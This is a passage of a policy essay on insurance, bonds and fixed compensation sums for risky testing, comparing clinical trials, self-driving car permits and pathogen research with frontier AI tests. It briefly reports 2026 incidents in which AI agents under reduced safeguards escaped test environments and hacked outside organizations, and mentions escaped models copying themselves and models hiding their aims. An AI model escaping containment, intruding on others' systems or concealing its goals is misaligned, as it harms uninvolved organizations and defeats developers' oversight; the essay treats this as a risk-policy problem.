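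German law sets a minimum of €500,000 per person for death or permanent inability to work, according to *Das bürgerliche Probandenrecht* (Swik, 2015), a talk on the legal position of trial participants. The current Medicines Act keeps this minimum. The insurance also pays when nobody is at fault. An older text of the act, in Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *AMG 40 ff*, already required cover that pays even when nobody else is liable for the injury. Austria also requires no-fault insurance, according to JUSLINE's *§ 40 AMG Verschuldensunabhängige Versicherung*.

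German insurers also limit what they will pay for a whole trial, and the customary limits rise in steps with enrollment.

| Participants | Customary limit for the whole trial | Full €500,000 payments it would fund |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | €5 million | 10 |
| 1,001 to 3,000 | €10 million | 20 |
| More than 3,000 | €15 million | 30 |

Total cover therefore grows much more slowly than the number of people at risk. A trial with ten participants has enough to compensate for the deaths of all of them, while a trial with 1,000 has enough for ten deaths, or 1% of participants. That is reasonable when injuries are independent, since a drug that had killed ten people would normally be withdrawn before it killed a hundred. The cover could be too small if one mistake hurt everyone at once.

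Swik lists two other limits on the cover, an exclusion for genetic damage and a cutoff ten years after the trial ends. That is still far longer than the six-month window that would have missed Anthropic's January accident. Alte Leipziger (2024), a German insurer, prices each trial individually after seeing the relevant details, so a sponsor with a riskier trial can expect to pay more.

In India, the regulator works out the sum for each death with a formula. It dates from 2013, and the government wrote it into the country's clinical trial rules in 2019. Koul (2013), in *CDSCO's compensation formula for clinical trial deaths*, gives it as

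compensation = B × F × R ÷ 99.37

B is a base amount of 800,000 rupees. F is an age factor taken from workers' compensation law, and is higher for younger participants. R reflects how ill the participant was when they joined the trial, and ranges from 0.5 for the terminally ill to 4 for healthy volunteers.

For a healthy volunteer who dies at 30, the age factor F is 207.98 and the risk factor R is 4, so the family receives about 6.7 million rupees, or around $70,000. For a terminally ill participant aged 65, F is 99.37 and R is 0.5, which gives 400,000 rupees. Mondaq's *Regulating Clinical Trials* gives a range of 400,000 to 7.36 million rupees, with a separate fixed sum for patients who were very likely to die within 30 days anyway. Because the formula sets the amount, the main thing left to dispute is the cause of death, which India's drug regulator decides after hearing from an independent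 expert committee (CDSCO, 2019).

India also has a good rule for the period before anyone knows the cause of an injury. The Gazette of India's *New Drugs CT Rules* (2019) entitle an injured participant to free medical care for as long as necessary, or until someone establishes that the trial didn't cause the injury. Investigators must report a serious injury within 24 hours. The fixed first payment suggested earlier for AI test accidents would serve the same purpose as this interim care.

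The United States requires much less. For research with more than minimal risk, federal rules require the consent form to explain whether compensation and medical treatment are available if someone is injured. They don't require the sponsor to offer either, so a sponsor can comply by stating that it will pay nothing. The form can't make participants give up their right to sue for negligence, but an injured person who sues has to prove fault. The country still has no general compensation system, though in 2011 a presidential bioethics commission recommended that the government study whether it needs one.

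### Northwick Park

On March 13, 2006, six healthy men in London took the first human doses of TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat leukemia and autoimmune disease. The sponsor was TeGenero, a small German start-up. It had hired Parexel, a much larger American company that runs trials for others, to conduct this one at a unit in Northwick Park Hospital. The dose was one five-hundredth of the amount monkeys had tolerated.

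Within about 90 minutes, the drug set off a violent immune reaction in all six, and they needed intensive care as their organs began to fail. All survived, but one lost his toes and parts of several fingers. Two other volunteers received a placebo and were unharmed.

British rules already required insurance or an indemnity to cover the sponsor's and investigator's liability, and the regulator and an ethics committee had both approved the trial. Press reports put TeGenero's cover at £2 million, or about £333,000 for each injured man. Germany's minimum for six people would have been €3 million, also roughly £2 million at the time. So a per-person minimum set by one of Europe's stricter laws would have given the men no more than they had. A man who lost earnings of £25,000 a year for 30 years would lose £750,000, before any medical costs.

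TeGenero, the trial's sponsor, filed for insolvency that July. The men received fairly small interim payments in the months after the accident. Because TeGenero was insolvent, their lawyers sought compensation from Parexel, and the claims ended in settlements whose terms mostly stayed private. As with Deepwater Horizon, the required cover was too small, so the victims depended on a large company being involved.

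The threat of ruin had not made the trial safe either, because TeGenero's managers evidently believed the dose was safe. The company lost everything it had, as much as any bond could have taken. The regulator's investigation found no contamination or dosing error that would explain the reaction and attributed it to an effect of the drug that nobody had predicted.

The British government asked a group of experts, led by the immunologist Gordon Duff, what should change. Their report, published in December 2006, dealt mainly with how to give a new drug to people for the first time:

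- For higher-risk drugs, researchers should start from the smallest dose likely to have any effect in humans, instead of working down from the dose that animals tolerate.
- They should give the drug to one person first and wait long enough to see a reaction before treating the next.
- The regulator should take outside expert advice before approving higher-risk first trials.

European guidelines took much the same approach in 2007. Industry bodies later published guidance on insurance for early trials, but Britain did not introduce a statutory minimum sum per person.

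The rules on dosing probably made the most difference. The six men received their infusions about ten minutes apart, and the first symptoms took around an hour to appear, so everyone had the drug before anyone was visibly ill. If the researchers had waited a day after dosing the first man, they would have injured one person instead of six. A lower dose would also have helped. Researchers in Russia later restarted trials of the same antibody at one-thousandth of the London dose and did not see the same reaction.

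Another accident happened in Rennes in January 2016, even though France required sponsors to carry cover of at least €1 million per victim and €6 million per trial, considerably more than TeGenero had. One volunteer fell ill on a Sunday evening while testing a drug for the Portuguese company Bial, and the staff gave the other five in the group another dose the next morning. The first volunteer died, and four of the others had neurological symptoms. European regulators tightened their guidelines on first trials in humans again in 2017. In both accidents, a rule about when to give the next dose would have prevented most of the injuries, though two cases can't show that insurance never makes a sponsor more careful.

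That lesson applies quite directly to AI tests. A regulator could require a developer to run a handful of agents with reduced safeguards and read the full logs before running more. A day's delay costs little compared with the sums discussed earlier, and the rule doesn't depend on what the developer owns or believes. It wouldn't catch everything, because some behavior may appear only when many agents can communicate, as they did before the attack on Hugging Face. But increasing the number of agents in steps, from ten to a hundred to a thousand, would at least give someone a chance to notice such behavior as it begins.

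### When the people at risk are strangers

Setting cover per person requires knowing who is at risk. The organizations that AI agents broke into in 2026 had not agreed to take part in any test, and no one could have listed them beforehand. Trial staff watch each volunteer for symptoms, but some of these organizations didn't notice the intrusion. An ethics committee can judge whether €3 million is enough for six people, but it would have no way to judge whether the same sum was enough for a hacking test connected to the internet by mistake.

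If a regulator copied the German approach and required $200,000 for each affected organization, with a limit of $10 million for the whole test, the money would fully cover 50 organizations. If an agent's malicious software spread to 5,000, each would get $2,000. A drug normally stays in the person who took it, so a trial that enrolls six people injures at most six, but software can copy itself to the computers of people the testers have never heard of.

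European legislators have recently faced a version of this problem, because some trials use genetically modified viruses that could spread beyond the participants. The final compromise text of the EU's new medicines law, in the Council of the European Union's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026), would amend Article 76 to require compensation systems to cover damage "caused to third persons or the environment" during a trial, as well as injuries to participants. Sponsors would also have to submit an environmental risk assessment for trials of genetically modified medicines. A committee of the European Medicines Agency would review it within 45 days, and the sponsor would have to show that it would carry out any safety measures set out in the committee's opinion.

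The law enters into force on December 23, 2026, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). Sidley's *EU Pharma Package* (2026) reports that many of the law's provisions have a 24-month transition period. If the amendment to Article 76 survived unchanged and has the same transition period, sponsors in Europe will need cover for harm to people outside the trial from the end of 2028. The law would then be one of the few that require financial assurance for harm a test does to people who aren't taking part.

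German insurers opposed the amendment for reasons closely relevant to AI. Their trade association, GDV, argues in *Revision of EU Pharmaceutical Regulation of the European Commission* that no-fault trial insurance "only works for a known group of people." The only person covered without enrolling is a participant's unborn child, if conceived before the trial. If outsiders could claim on the same policy, they might use up the money meant for participants. GDV also says that insurers can't calculate a premium for "any damage" to third parties or the environment, and that ethics committees lack the expertise to judge whether such cover is adequate.

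The warning that insurers might withdraw is plausible, even though they have an interest in avoiding obligations they find hard to price. GDV says that only a small number of companies offer trial insurance, and that many ordinary liability policies exclude genetic engineering because the risk is difficult to assess. There are even fewer AI insurers, and they would have the same difficulty with an unfamiliar model.

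The association argues that compulsory cover is unnecessary because it knows of no case in which a clinical trial harmed third parties or the environment. This argument would not help an AI developer, since AI tests have already harmed outsiders several times. The association also thinks the approval process should deal with risks to outsiders directly, since "insurance does not prevent damage." That claim is too sweeping, given how Michigan's tank owners responded to risk-based premiums, but it fits what happened in London and Rennes.

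The association's fallback proposal would suit AI tests better than a single policy. It consists of separate policies for participants, other people and the environment, so that claims of one kind can't exhaust the money for another. An AI regulator could similarly use a small no-fault fund for fixed first payments and a larger liability policy for proven losses. The fund would work much like trial insurance, but the liability policy would still need a limit, which couldn't be calculated from a list of named people.

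The medical model needs little change when an AI test has participants. Developers sometimes recruit volunteers to see whether a model helps novices with a dangerous task or manipulates the people who talk to it, and the EU's rules on real-world testing generally require informed consent. The organizers know how many people they have enrolled and can ask an ethics committee to review the plan. A legislature could already require no-fault cover for each participant in these studies. Most would probably be cheap to insure, since talking to a chatbot for an hour is usually much less dangerous than taking an untried drug.

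## Self-driving test bonds: one sum fixed by law

A company that tests a self-driving car on public roads puts strangers at risk, and they can't be counted in advance as clinical trial participants can. California therefore uses a flat sum, requiring a manufacturer to show before testing there that it can pay $5 million in court judgments for deaths, injuries and property damage.

*Order to Adopt*, the testing regulations that California's Department of Motor Vehicles finalized in April 2026, lets a manufacturer use insurance, a surety bond or a certificate of self-insurance. The manufacturer can't deposit cash instead of a bond.

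The $5 million covers the company's whole fleet, whatever its size. Only the permit fee rises with the number of cars. It is $3,600 for up to ten cars and $50 for each further group of ten, so a company testing 1,000 cars would pay $8,550. According to FindLaw, California also required $5 million for a single pilot project of driverless vehicles at a former naval weapons station, although those vehicles had to stay below 35 miles per hour.

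### Where the figure came from

The legislature set the $5 million figure in 2012, in SB 1298. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Bill Analysis* (2012) mentions it twice but gives no reason for it. Google and a federation of insurers supported the bill. Two carmakers' associations opposed it, but the objection described in the analysis was about lawsuits over equipment that other companies had added to their cars, not about the bond. Legislators may simply have picked a round number that looked large beside ordinary car insurance. California drivers at the time needed only $15,000 of cover for each person they injured.

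The California DMV rewrote much of its testing rules in 2025 and 2026 without changing the sum. Its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) did not list the sections on insurance, bonds and self-insurance among those to amend. The DMV could not have lowered the amount because it is set by statute. Adjusted for inflation, the amount would be about $7 million by 2026.

Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that the new rules also allow trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds. A loaded truck can weigh 20 times as much as a car, but its manufacturer has to show the same $5 million in financial assurance.

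### What other states require

According to *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance* (Smith, 2026), 38 states had laws on liability cover for self-driving vehicles by July 2026. None required more than $10 million, and half required no more than they do for ordinary cars.

| State | Required cover | Does it grow with the test fleet? |
|---|---|---|
| California | $5 million | No |
| Nevada, 2012 | $1 million to $3 million | Yes, in steps that stop above ten cars |
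| Nevada, since 2013 | $5 million | No |
| New York, 2017 | $5 million policy | Accounts differ |
| Massachusetts | $10 million umbrella policy, on top of smaller policies | No |
| Arizona | $25,000 per injured person, $50,000 for all injuries in an accident, $15,000 for property | The limits apply to each accident |

Nevada is the only state here that clearly tied the bond to the number of cars. Under Nevada DMV's *Adopted Regulation of the Department of Motor Vehicles* (2012), a company posted $1 million to test up to five cars, $2 million for six to ten, and $3 million for more than ten. That was $200,000 a car for a fleet of five, but would have been only $30,000 a car for a fleet of 100. In 2013 the legislature set a flat bond of $5 million, which Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 482A* still requires. The bond rose most for the smallest testers, from $1 million to $5 million.

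New York opened its roads to self-driving test cars in 2017 and required a $5 million insurance policy. Automotive Fleet described a policy for each vehicle, while Gardner Business Media's *New York State Agrees to Permit Tests of Self-Driving Cars* described one policy for the whole fleet. A company with ten cars would need $50 million of coverage under the first reading and $5 million under the second. A later plan to allow robotaxis outside New York City would have required at least $5 million of financial security and a $1 million fee, but the governor withdrew the plan in February 2026, according to WGY's *Hochul Removes Self-Driving Car Expansion From State Budget* (2026).

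Arizona requires the least of the states in the table. Its minimum for one person's death is a two-hundredth of California's sum.

Companies can choose to test in the state with easier rules. In December 2016, Uber began testing cars in San Francisco without a California permit, arguing that it didn't need one because a human was always monitoring the car. The DMV revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them. The dispute was about the permit rather than the $5 million requirement, but an AI developer could move its tests just as easily, with no vehicles to transport.

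### What real accidents cost

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept reclassifying her and never correctly predicted her path. The backup driver had been looking at a phone. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had cut the staff in each car from two to one. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks for an undisclosed amount.

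The second case is Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors controlled. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. According to press reports, Cruise settled with her for between $8 million and $12 million, well over the sum that California required for a company's entire fleet.

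NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, estimated that each death in an ordinary crash had an economic cost of about $1.6 million in 2019, mostly in lost earnings and household work. Adding the value of the lost years of life raised the total to about $11.3 million. California's $5 million would cover the economic cost of three deaths, but less than half of the full cost of one.

The required sum is tiny for the companies that do most of the testing. Uber had revenue of nearly $8 billion in the year before the Tempe crash. Investors valued Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, at $126 billion in February 2026, about 25,000 times the required sum.

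### What the $5 million does

The $5 million requirement can hardly deter companies of that size. They would have to pay a judgment in full with or without it, and California lets them satisfy it with a certificate showing that they can pay. The same requirement in Arizona would not have given Uber a noticeably stronger reason to keep two people in each car.

The fixed sum works better as a minimum for victims. If a small startup injured someone and went bankrupt, the insurer or surety would still pay up to $5 million, which is enough for most single injuries. It would not be enough for a crash involving a full minibus, or for several accidents in the same year. Maine avoids the second problem by requiring $5 million for each occurrence.

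The rule may also keep out companies that aren't serious, since a startup has to persuade an insurer or a surety to back it. Business Insurance's *California offers options for prototype coverage* quotes an insurance lawyer who called the bond "fairly substantial." But at the 1% to 2% surety fee used earlier, the bond would cost $50,000 to $100,000 a year, less than one engineer's salary. More than 60 companies held California testing permits around 2020, so the requirement can't have been much of an obstacle.

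These rules do not address whether manufacturers test honestly. The surety pays when the manufacturer fails to pay a judgment, so a company that hid a dangerous fault without hurting anyone would lose nothing under the bond. In 2012 the Assembly committee's staff suggested having an independent body, such as a University of California institute or the highway patrol, evaluate test results before the public could use the cars. The legislature left certification to the manufacturers. The DMV's 2025 proposal still described the system as self-certification, though the DMV now reviews a detailed safety case before it issues a permit.

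### Suspending the permit

The DMV's power to stop a company from driving is a much stronger threat than the $5 million. It suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service on October 24, 2023, 22 days after the accident. Its main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had not shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate concluded that its staff had tried to play the whole video to regulators, sometimes over a poor connection, but had not mentioned the dragging.

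Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days later. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it laid off about 900 people, roughly a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later. The suspension was only one cause, since Cruise had been losing billions of dollars a year and General Motors also cited growing competition. Even so, the suspension cost Cruise far more than the penalties for its poor disclosure, which totaled about $2.1 million across three agencies.

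Arizona has used this power even though it requires almost no insurance. Its governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after Herzberg's death, and Uber closed its Arizona operation that May.

The DMV's action against Waymo was narrower. On November 11, 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways under both the company's commercial and driverless-testing permits (MyNewsLA, *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). Three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280 (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo had made corrections after earlier incidents in construction zones, but its cars kept entering them. The bar will stay in place until Waymo fixes the problems (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*,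 2026).

Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries, so a $5 million bond would have paid nothing and put no pressure on the company. The DMV could still act because its rules define an imminent hazard by the likelihood of a severe injury and don't require that one has already happened. Waymo then paused its freeway rides in every market, although the order covered only California (Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

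The 2026 rules let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or driving in bad weather, so the agency no longer has to choose between a warning and a shutdown. Under the freeway bar, Waymo kept running on city streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week. At an illustrative $20 a ride, a complete stop would cost Waymo more than $5 million in revenue within four days. If the freeway bar eliminated one ride in 20, the loss would reach $5 million in ten weeks.

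Suspending a company's testing license does not compensate victims, and it barely threatens a startup that has no revenue to lose and was already about to run out of money. It also depends on officials who are willing to suspend a popular company. Nevada's 2012 regulation sensibly combined suspension with a bond. The state could suspend a company's testing license if the company failed to pay a judgment, so even a company whose bond didn't cover the judgment had a reason to pay the rest.

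An AI regulator could copy the DMV's graduated powers, for example by cutting off a test's internet access until the developer had fixed its monitoring. It would also need published grounds for using them, like the DMV's.

### A record that insurers can price

Self-driving companies now have enough experience for an insurer to estimate their losses. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026). The comparison is Waymo's own, but federal rules require companies to report crashes, so outsiders can check much of the data.

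Insurance claims are even more useful for setting a premium. In a 2024 study with Waymo, the reinsurer Swiss Re counted two bodily injury claims in 25.3 million driverless miles, where it would have expected about 26 from human drivers. At that rate, a fleet driving 100 million miles a year would produce about eight such claims. If each cost an illustrative $250,000, the insurer would expect to pay $2 million a year. It could start from that estimate and charge more because two claims are a very small sample.

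Nobody can do this calculation for frontier AI. Developers have disclosed dozens of accidents, mostly without saying what they cost. There is also no agreed unit equivalent to the mile, since a test with one agent and a test with 1,200 agents both count as one test.

Physics also limits the losses from a self-driving car. A car can hurt only the people near it, and it usually stops after it hits something. A fleet can share a software fault, and Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars because of one. But each accident still happens on one street, and the company can park its other cars after the first accident. Under the new California rules, a company must start directing its cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message.

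California's rules also exclude some of the vehicles that could do the most damage, such as trucks carrying bulk liquids, oversize loads or hazardous materials. The state therefore doesn't have to decide whether $5 million would cover the explosion of a driverless gasoline tanker in a tunnel. A regulator that wanted a flat sum for AI tests could similarly reserve it for low-risk ones, such as those on computers with no outside connection. But it could not assume that the damage would be limited as it is with a car, because an escaped model could copy itself.

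## Why catastrophic losses outgrow any posted sum

Most accidents during AI testing would probably be small, but a few could be thousands of times larger and cause most of the total damage. A bond big enough to cover almost every accident might then pay for less than half of the total harm.

### How rare accidents can do most of the damage

Adult heights cluster around an average, and no adult is ten times as tall as another. But a few people own thousands of times as much wealth as most others. Insurers often model large losses with the Pareto distribution, named after Vilfredo Pareto, the Italian economist who studied this pattern of wealth in the 1890s.

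Suppose every accident does at least m dollars of damage. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that an accident does more than x dollars of damage is

(m/x)^a

The tail exponent a sets how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. A loss above $2 billion is a quarter as likely as a loss above $1 billion if a is 2, and half as likely if a is 1.

As long as a is above 1, the average accident costs m × a/(a − 1), where m is the smallest loss. If m is $10 million, the average is $20 million when a is 2 and $110 million when a is 1.1. The median losses are much closer, at about $14 million and $19 million, so an insurer with only a handful of claims could easily confuse the two cases.

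Now suppose the developer has posted a sum C. The average loss that falls within that sum is

m × [a/(a − 1) − (1/(a − 1)) × (m/C)^(a − 1)]

The formula adds up the chance that the damage reaches each successive dollar, up to C. If C is $500 million and a is 2, it gives $10 million × (2 − 0.02), or $19.8 million, which is 99% of the average loss. If a is 1.1, it gives $10 million × (11 − 6.76), or $42.4 million, which is only 39% of the average loss.

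| Tail exponent a | Average accident | Accidents above $500 million | Average loss within the $500 million | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $20 million | 1 in 2,500 | $19.8 million | 99% |
| 1.5 | $30 million | 1 in 350 | $27.2 million | 91% |
| 1.1 | $110 million | 1 in 74 | $42.4 million | 39% |
| 1 | Infinite | 1 in 50 | $49.1 million | None of an infinite average |

The average loss becomes infinite at a tail exponent of 1 because doubling the size of a loss halves its probability. A loss of $1 billion to $2 billion is half as likely as one of $500 million to $1 billion but does twice the damage, so both ranges add the same amount to the average, as does each further doubling. Actual losses are limited by how much there is in the world to destroy. If the worst possible loss were $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, the average accident would cost $171 million, and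 the posted $500 million would cover 29% of expected losses.

Nobody knows the exponent for AI accidents, because developers have estimated the cost of so few of them. Loss estimates for a catastrophic cyberattack, the closest established risk, vary widely. Trout lists a 2019 estimate of $23.8 billion in insured American losses and a 2023 estimate of $1.1 trillion in American economic losses over five years. He thinks different definitions explain much of the gap.

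If the tail is heavy, a posted sum does little to encourage the precautions that matter most. Suppose a startup can lose only the $500 million it posted and expects one accident every ten years, with a = 1.1. A precaution that halves the chance of an accident prevents $5.5 million of expected harm a year but saves the startup only $2.1 million a year, so the startup won't pay $3 million a year for it.

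The startup has no financial incentive to buy a precaution that keeps accidents from growing past $500 million, such as a system that can find and shut down every copy of an escaped model. The system would prevent $6.8 million of expected harm a year, but all of that harm is above the amount the startup can lose. An insurer with a $500 million limit would have no reason to offer a discount for it either. A developer as rich as Alphabet would have a reason to buy the system because it could lose far more than its bond, but the same problem arises for losses greater than Alphabet's worth.

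### How much insurers can pay

Trout expects the market for catastrophic AI cover to fail at about $500 million, the sum in the example, even at premiums of 6% to 10% of the policy limit. In other industries, the largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions. Some companies hold several policies, and Trout estimates that any one firm could assemble at most about $20 billion in cover.

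American property and casualty insurers together had a surplus of about $1.1 trillion in 2023. Surplus is what insurers own beyond what they expect to owe, and it has to absorb bad years in every line of business, from hurricanes to car crashes. Trout estimates from premiums that these insurers have promised a total of $30 trillion to $45 trillion of cover. They can safely promise that much because they can assume their customers' houses won't all burn down in the same year. An AI failure that hit thousands of policyholders at once would break that assumption.

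Weil estimates that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, which is more than 14 times the insurers' entire $1.1 trillion surplus and 800 times the $20 billion limit on what one firm could buy. When the tail is heavy, raising the limit helps little. If a is 1.1, a $20 billion policy would cover 57% of the average loss, and one backed by the whole $1.1 trillion would cover 72%.

Insurers look for risks with many independent customers, losses with a clear cause and date, and a probability they can calculate. Frontier AI has only a few customers, who use similar methods and may share the same flaws, and almost no history of losses. In an ordinary new market, insurers sell small policies and use the resulting claims to set prices. Trout points out that this doesn't work for a catastrophe that may happen once, and that insurers usually leave such markets. Terrorism cover became hard to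 afford after September 11, 2001, and early nuclear plants couldn't get cover until the government stepped in.

In Trout's review of past catastrophes, insurers did fairly well with dangers they knew about but couldn't measure precisely, such as nuclear accidents and the effect of a pandemic on life insurance. They suffered ruinous losses from dangers they hadn't considered, including the September 11 attacks and the long closures of businesses during COVID-19. The events of 2026 may therefore have made hacking by escaped agents easier to insure, because underwriters now know to consider it, but they didn't help with dangers that nobody has thought of.

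### Policies that leave AI out

Many insurers have responded to AI by excluding it from their policies. Trout reported that by late 2025 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. He predicted that if many insurers adopted such exclusions, even small AI losses could quickly lose coverage.

In August 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers as preparing to exclude AI risk. By November, the exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes. That month, Lucas (2026) warned brokers in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that most of their clients had not checked.

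Most insurers' policies still don't mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). This could lead to disputes over claims. Courts tend to read an ambiguous policy in the customer's favor, which gives insurers a reason to exclude AI explicitly. But Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects exclusions to cause disputes too. Companies now use AI to draft marketing and screen job applicants, so an insurer could try to apply a broadly worded exclusion to almost any claim.

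*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) treats insurers' withdrawal as an economic problem and proposes four policies to build an AI insurance market. The withdrawal is also a problem for any law requiring developers to carry insurance. If the law let insurers choose their exclusions, a developer could comply by buying coverage that paid nothing for the disasters the law was meant to cover.

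Before it went public, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, by Zeballos-Roig, reports the company's statement that no single insurer may have the capacity to cover such a loss. Companies list even unlikely dangers in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic expects a disaster. But Sellers also reported that Anthropic's insurance had not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that the company had promised to cover some other parties' losses without any upper limit.

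### The same problem in pathogen research

Biologists have argued about a similar risk for more than a decade. In 2012, research groups published experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The virus often kills the people it infects. The researchers wanted to learn how a pandemic might start, but critics feared that a laboratory accident could cause one. In 2014, the US government paused funding for such work.

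Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the danger in steps:

1. American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, recorded four accidental infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year for each laboratory.
2. An infected worker would have a 5% to 60% chance of starting a global outbreak. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does this work.
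3. A flu pandemic infects 24% to 38% of the world's population, and this virus might kill 1% to 60% of those infected.

The result is an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. In almost every year nobody would die, and the average comes entirely from the small chance of a disaster that could kill more than a billion people. Lipsitch and Inglesby warned that the figures could be too high, since most of these experiments take place in laboratories with extra safeguards. The figures could also be too low, since some countries have weaker standards.

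Ron Fouchier, who ran one of the ferret experiments, reached a very different answer in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He pointed out that none of the four infections involved a virus, then lowered his estimate of the risk to account for each safeguard at his laboratory in Rotterdam. He assumed that airtight cabinets, training and other measures cut infections by a factor of ten, vaccination by almost three and antiviral drugs by five. He also assumed vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker 100 times less contagious, and quarantine would cut the spread by another factor of 100. He concluded that an infection would escape his laboratory and spread less than once in 33 billion years.

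Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in their *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, called several of these factors arbitrary. Quarantine works only if somebody notices the infection, and workers often don't know how they were infected. In three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent dangerous material out of the secure laboratory believing it was harmless, so safeguards inside the laboratory could not have helped.

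The critics have the stronger argument. Fouchier multiplied the failure probabilities of his safeguards as if each would fail independently, but a single mistake can defeat them all. Anthropic's test accidents happened in a similar way, when a misunderstanding with Irregular left the exercises connected to the internet. Fouchier was probably right that his laboratory was safer than average, but a later government-commissioned study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific produced an estimate much closer to his critics'. It put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in this kind of American research at 0.002% to 0.1%, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*.

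An insurer would have struggled to price the risk of a laboratory starting a pandemic because estimates of that risk differed so widely. If each death counted as a loss of $1 million, the fair annual premium for one laboratory would be between $2 billion and $1.4 trillion under Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate. Under Fouchier's, it would be less than $43,000, even if the pandemic killed 1.4 billion people.

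### Charging for the risk in advance

*Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016) suggested that laboratories should pay for the risk anyway, and *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) developed the idea. A funder would add the price of the risk to the cost of a project and then judge whether the science was worth the total. The laboratory could pay in one of two ways.

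Under the first approach, the law would hold laboratories liable for accidents even when they were not negligent, and would require them to buy insurance. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a pandemic would cost more than even the largest reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) could pay, so the law might cap liability. A regulator would then have to deal with the most extreme risks.

One option is for a public body to estimate the expected harm and charge the laboratory that amount. The laboratory would not have to find an insurer, and nobody would have to prove afterwards which laboratory caused a pandemic.

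A charge based on the average loss can be affordable even when the worst loss is more than the developer could post. In the earlier example, a developer with $10 billion has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion accident. A charge equal to the expected harm would be $1 billion a year. The $100 million precaution that halves the chance would cut the charge by $500 million, so the developer would buy it.

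The result depends on the public body's estimate of the risk. If it put the risk at 0.1%, the precaution would save only $50 million in charges, and the developer would need other reasons to buy it. Developers would lobby hard for the lower figure. The charge also would not compensate victims, because years of payments would cover only a small part of the damage.

In *How to Regulate Gain-of-Function Research*, Pielke suggests that governments allow risky pandemic research only if private insurers will cover the harm from an accident. If insurers refused, the rule would amount to a ban, which may be sensible for a virus that would not exist without the experiment. It makes less sense for AI testing, because the model already exists when the test begins, and canceling the test leaves its dangers undiscovered. A rule like Pielke's would fit better before a developer trains the model.

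### Do ordinary precautions also prevent disasters?

Weil has a good reply to the problem of uninsurable losses. He argues that catastrophes are largely prevented by the same measures that prevent insurable harm, such as better security against model theft, stronger containment during tests, and closer monitoring of agents. Insurers that rewarded developers for these measures would therefore also reduce the risk of catastrophe, even though no policy covered it. He cites the break-in at Hugging Face, where weakened safeguards and failed containment led to a fairly small accident, and says the gravest scenarios would involve the same failures.

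The argument is strongest for containment. An agent has to get out of its test environment before it can damage one company or a thousand, so blocking its internet connection prevents both. Security against theft is similar, since a thief could use a stolen model to commit fraud or attack a power grid. Monitoring that lets staff stop an agent within an hour also limits accidents of any size.

Even for these measures, insurance would pay for too little. In the startup example, a precaution that reduces all accidents equally earns the startup only 39% of its value to society. The startup will therefore skip some expensive precautions that are worth having.

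The argument is weaker where the common harms and the catastrophic ones have different causes. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits in which those two kinds of case were the most common. An insurer that set premiums from this history would reward developers for filtering copyrighted text and blocking fake images of real people. Neither measure would stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen or hiding its aims from its developer. The exclusions make this worse, because an insurer that doesn't cover a disaster has no financial reason to ask about it.

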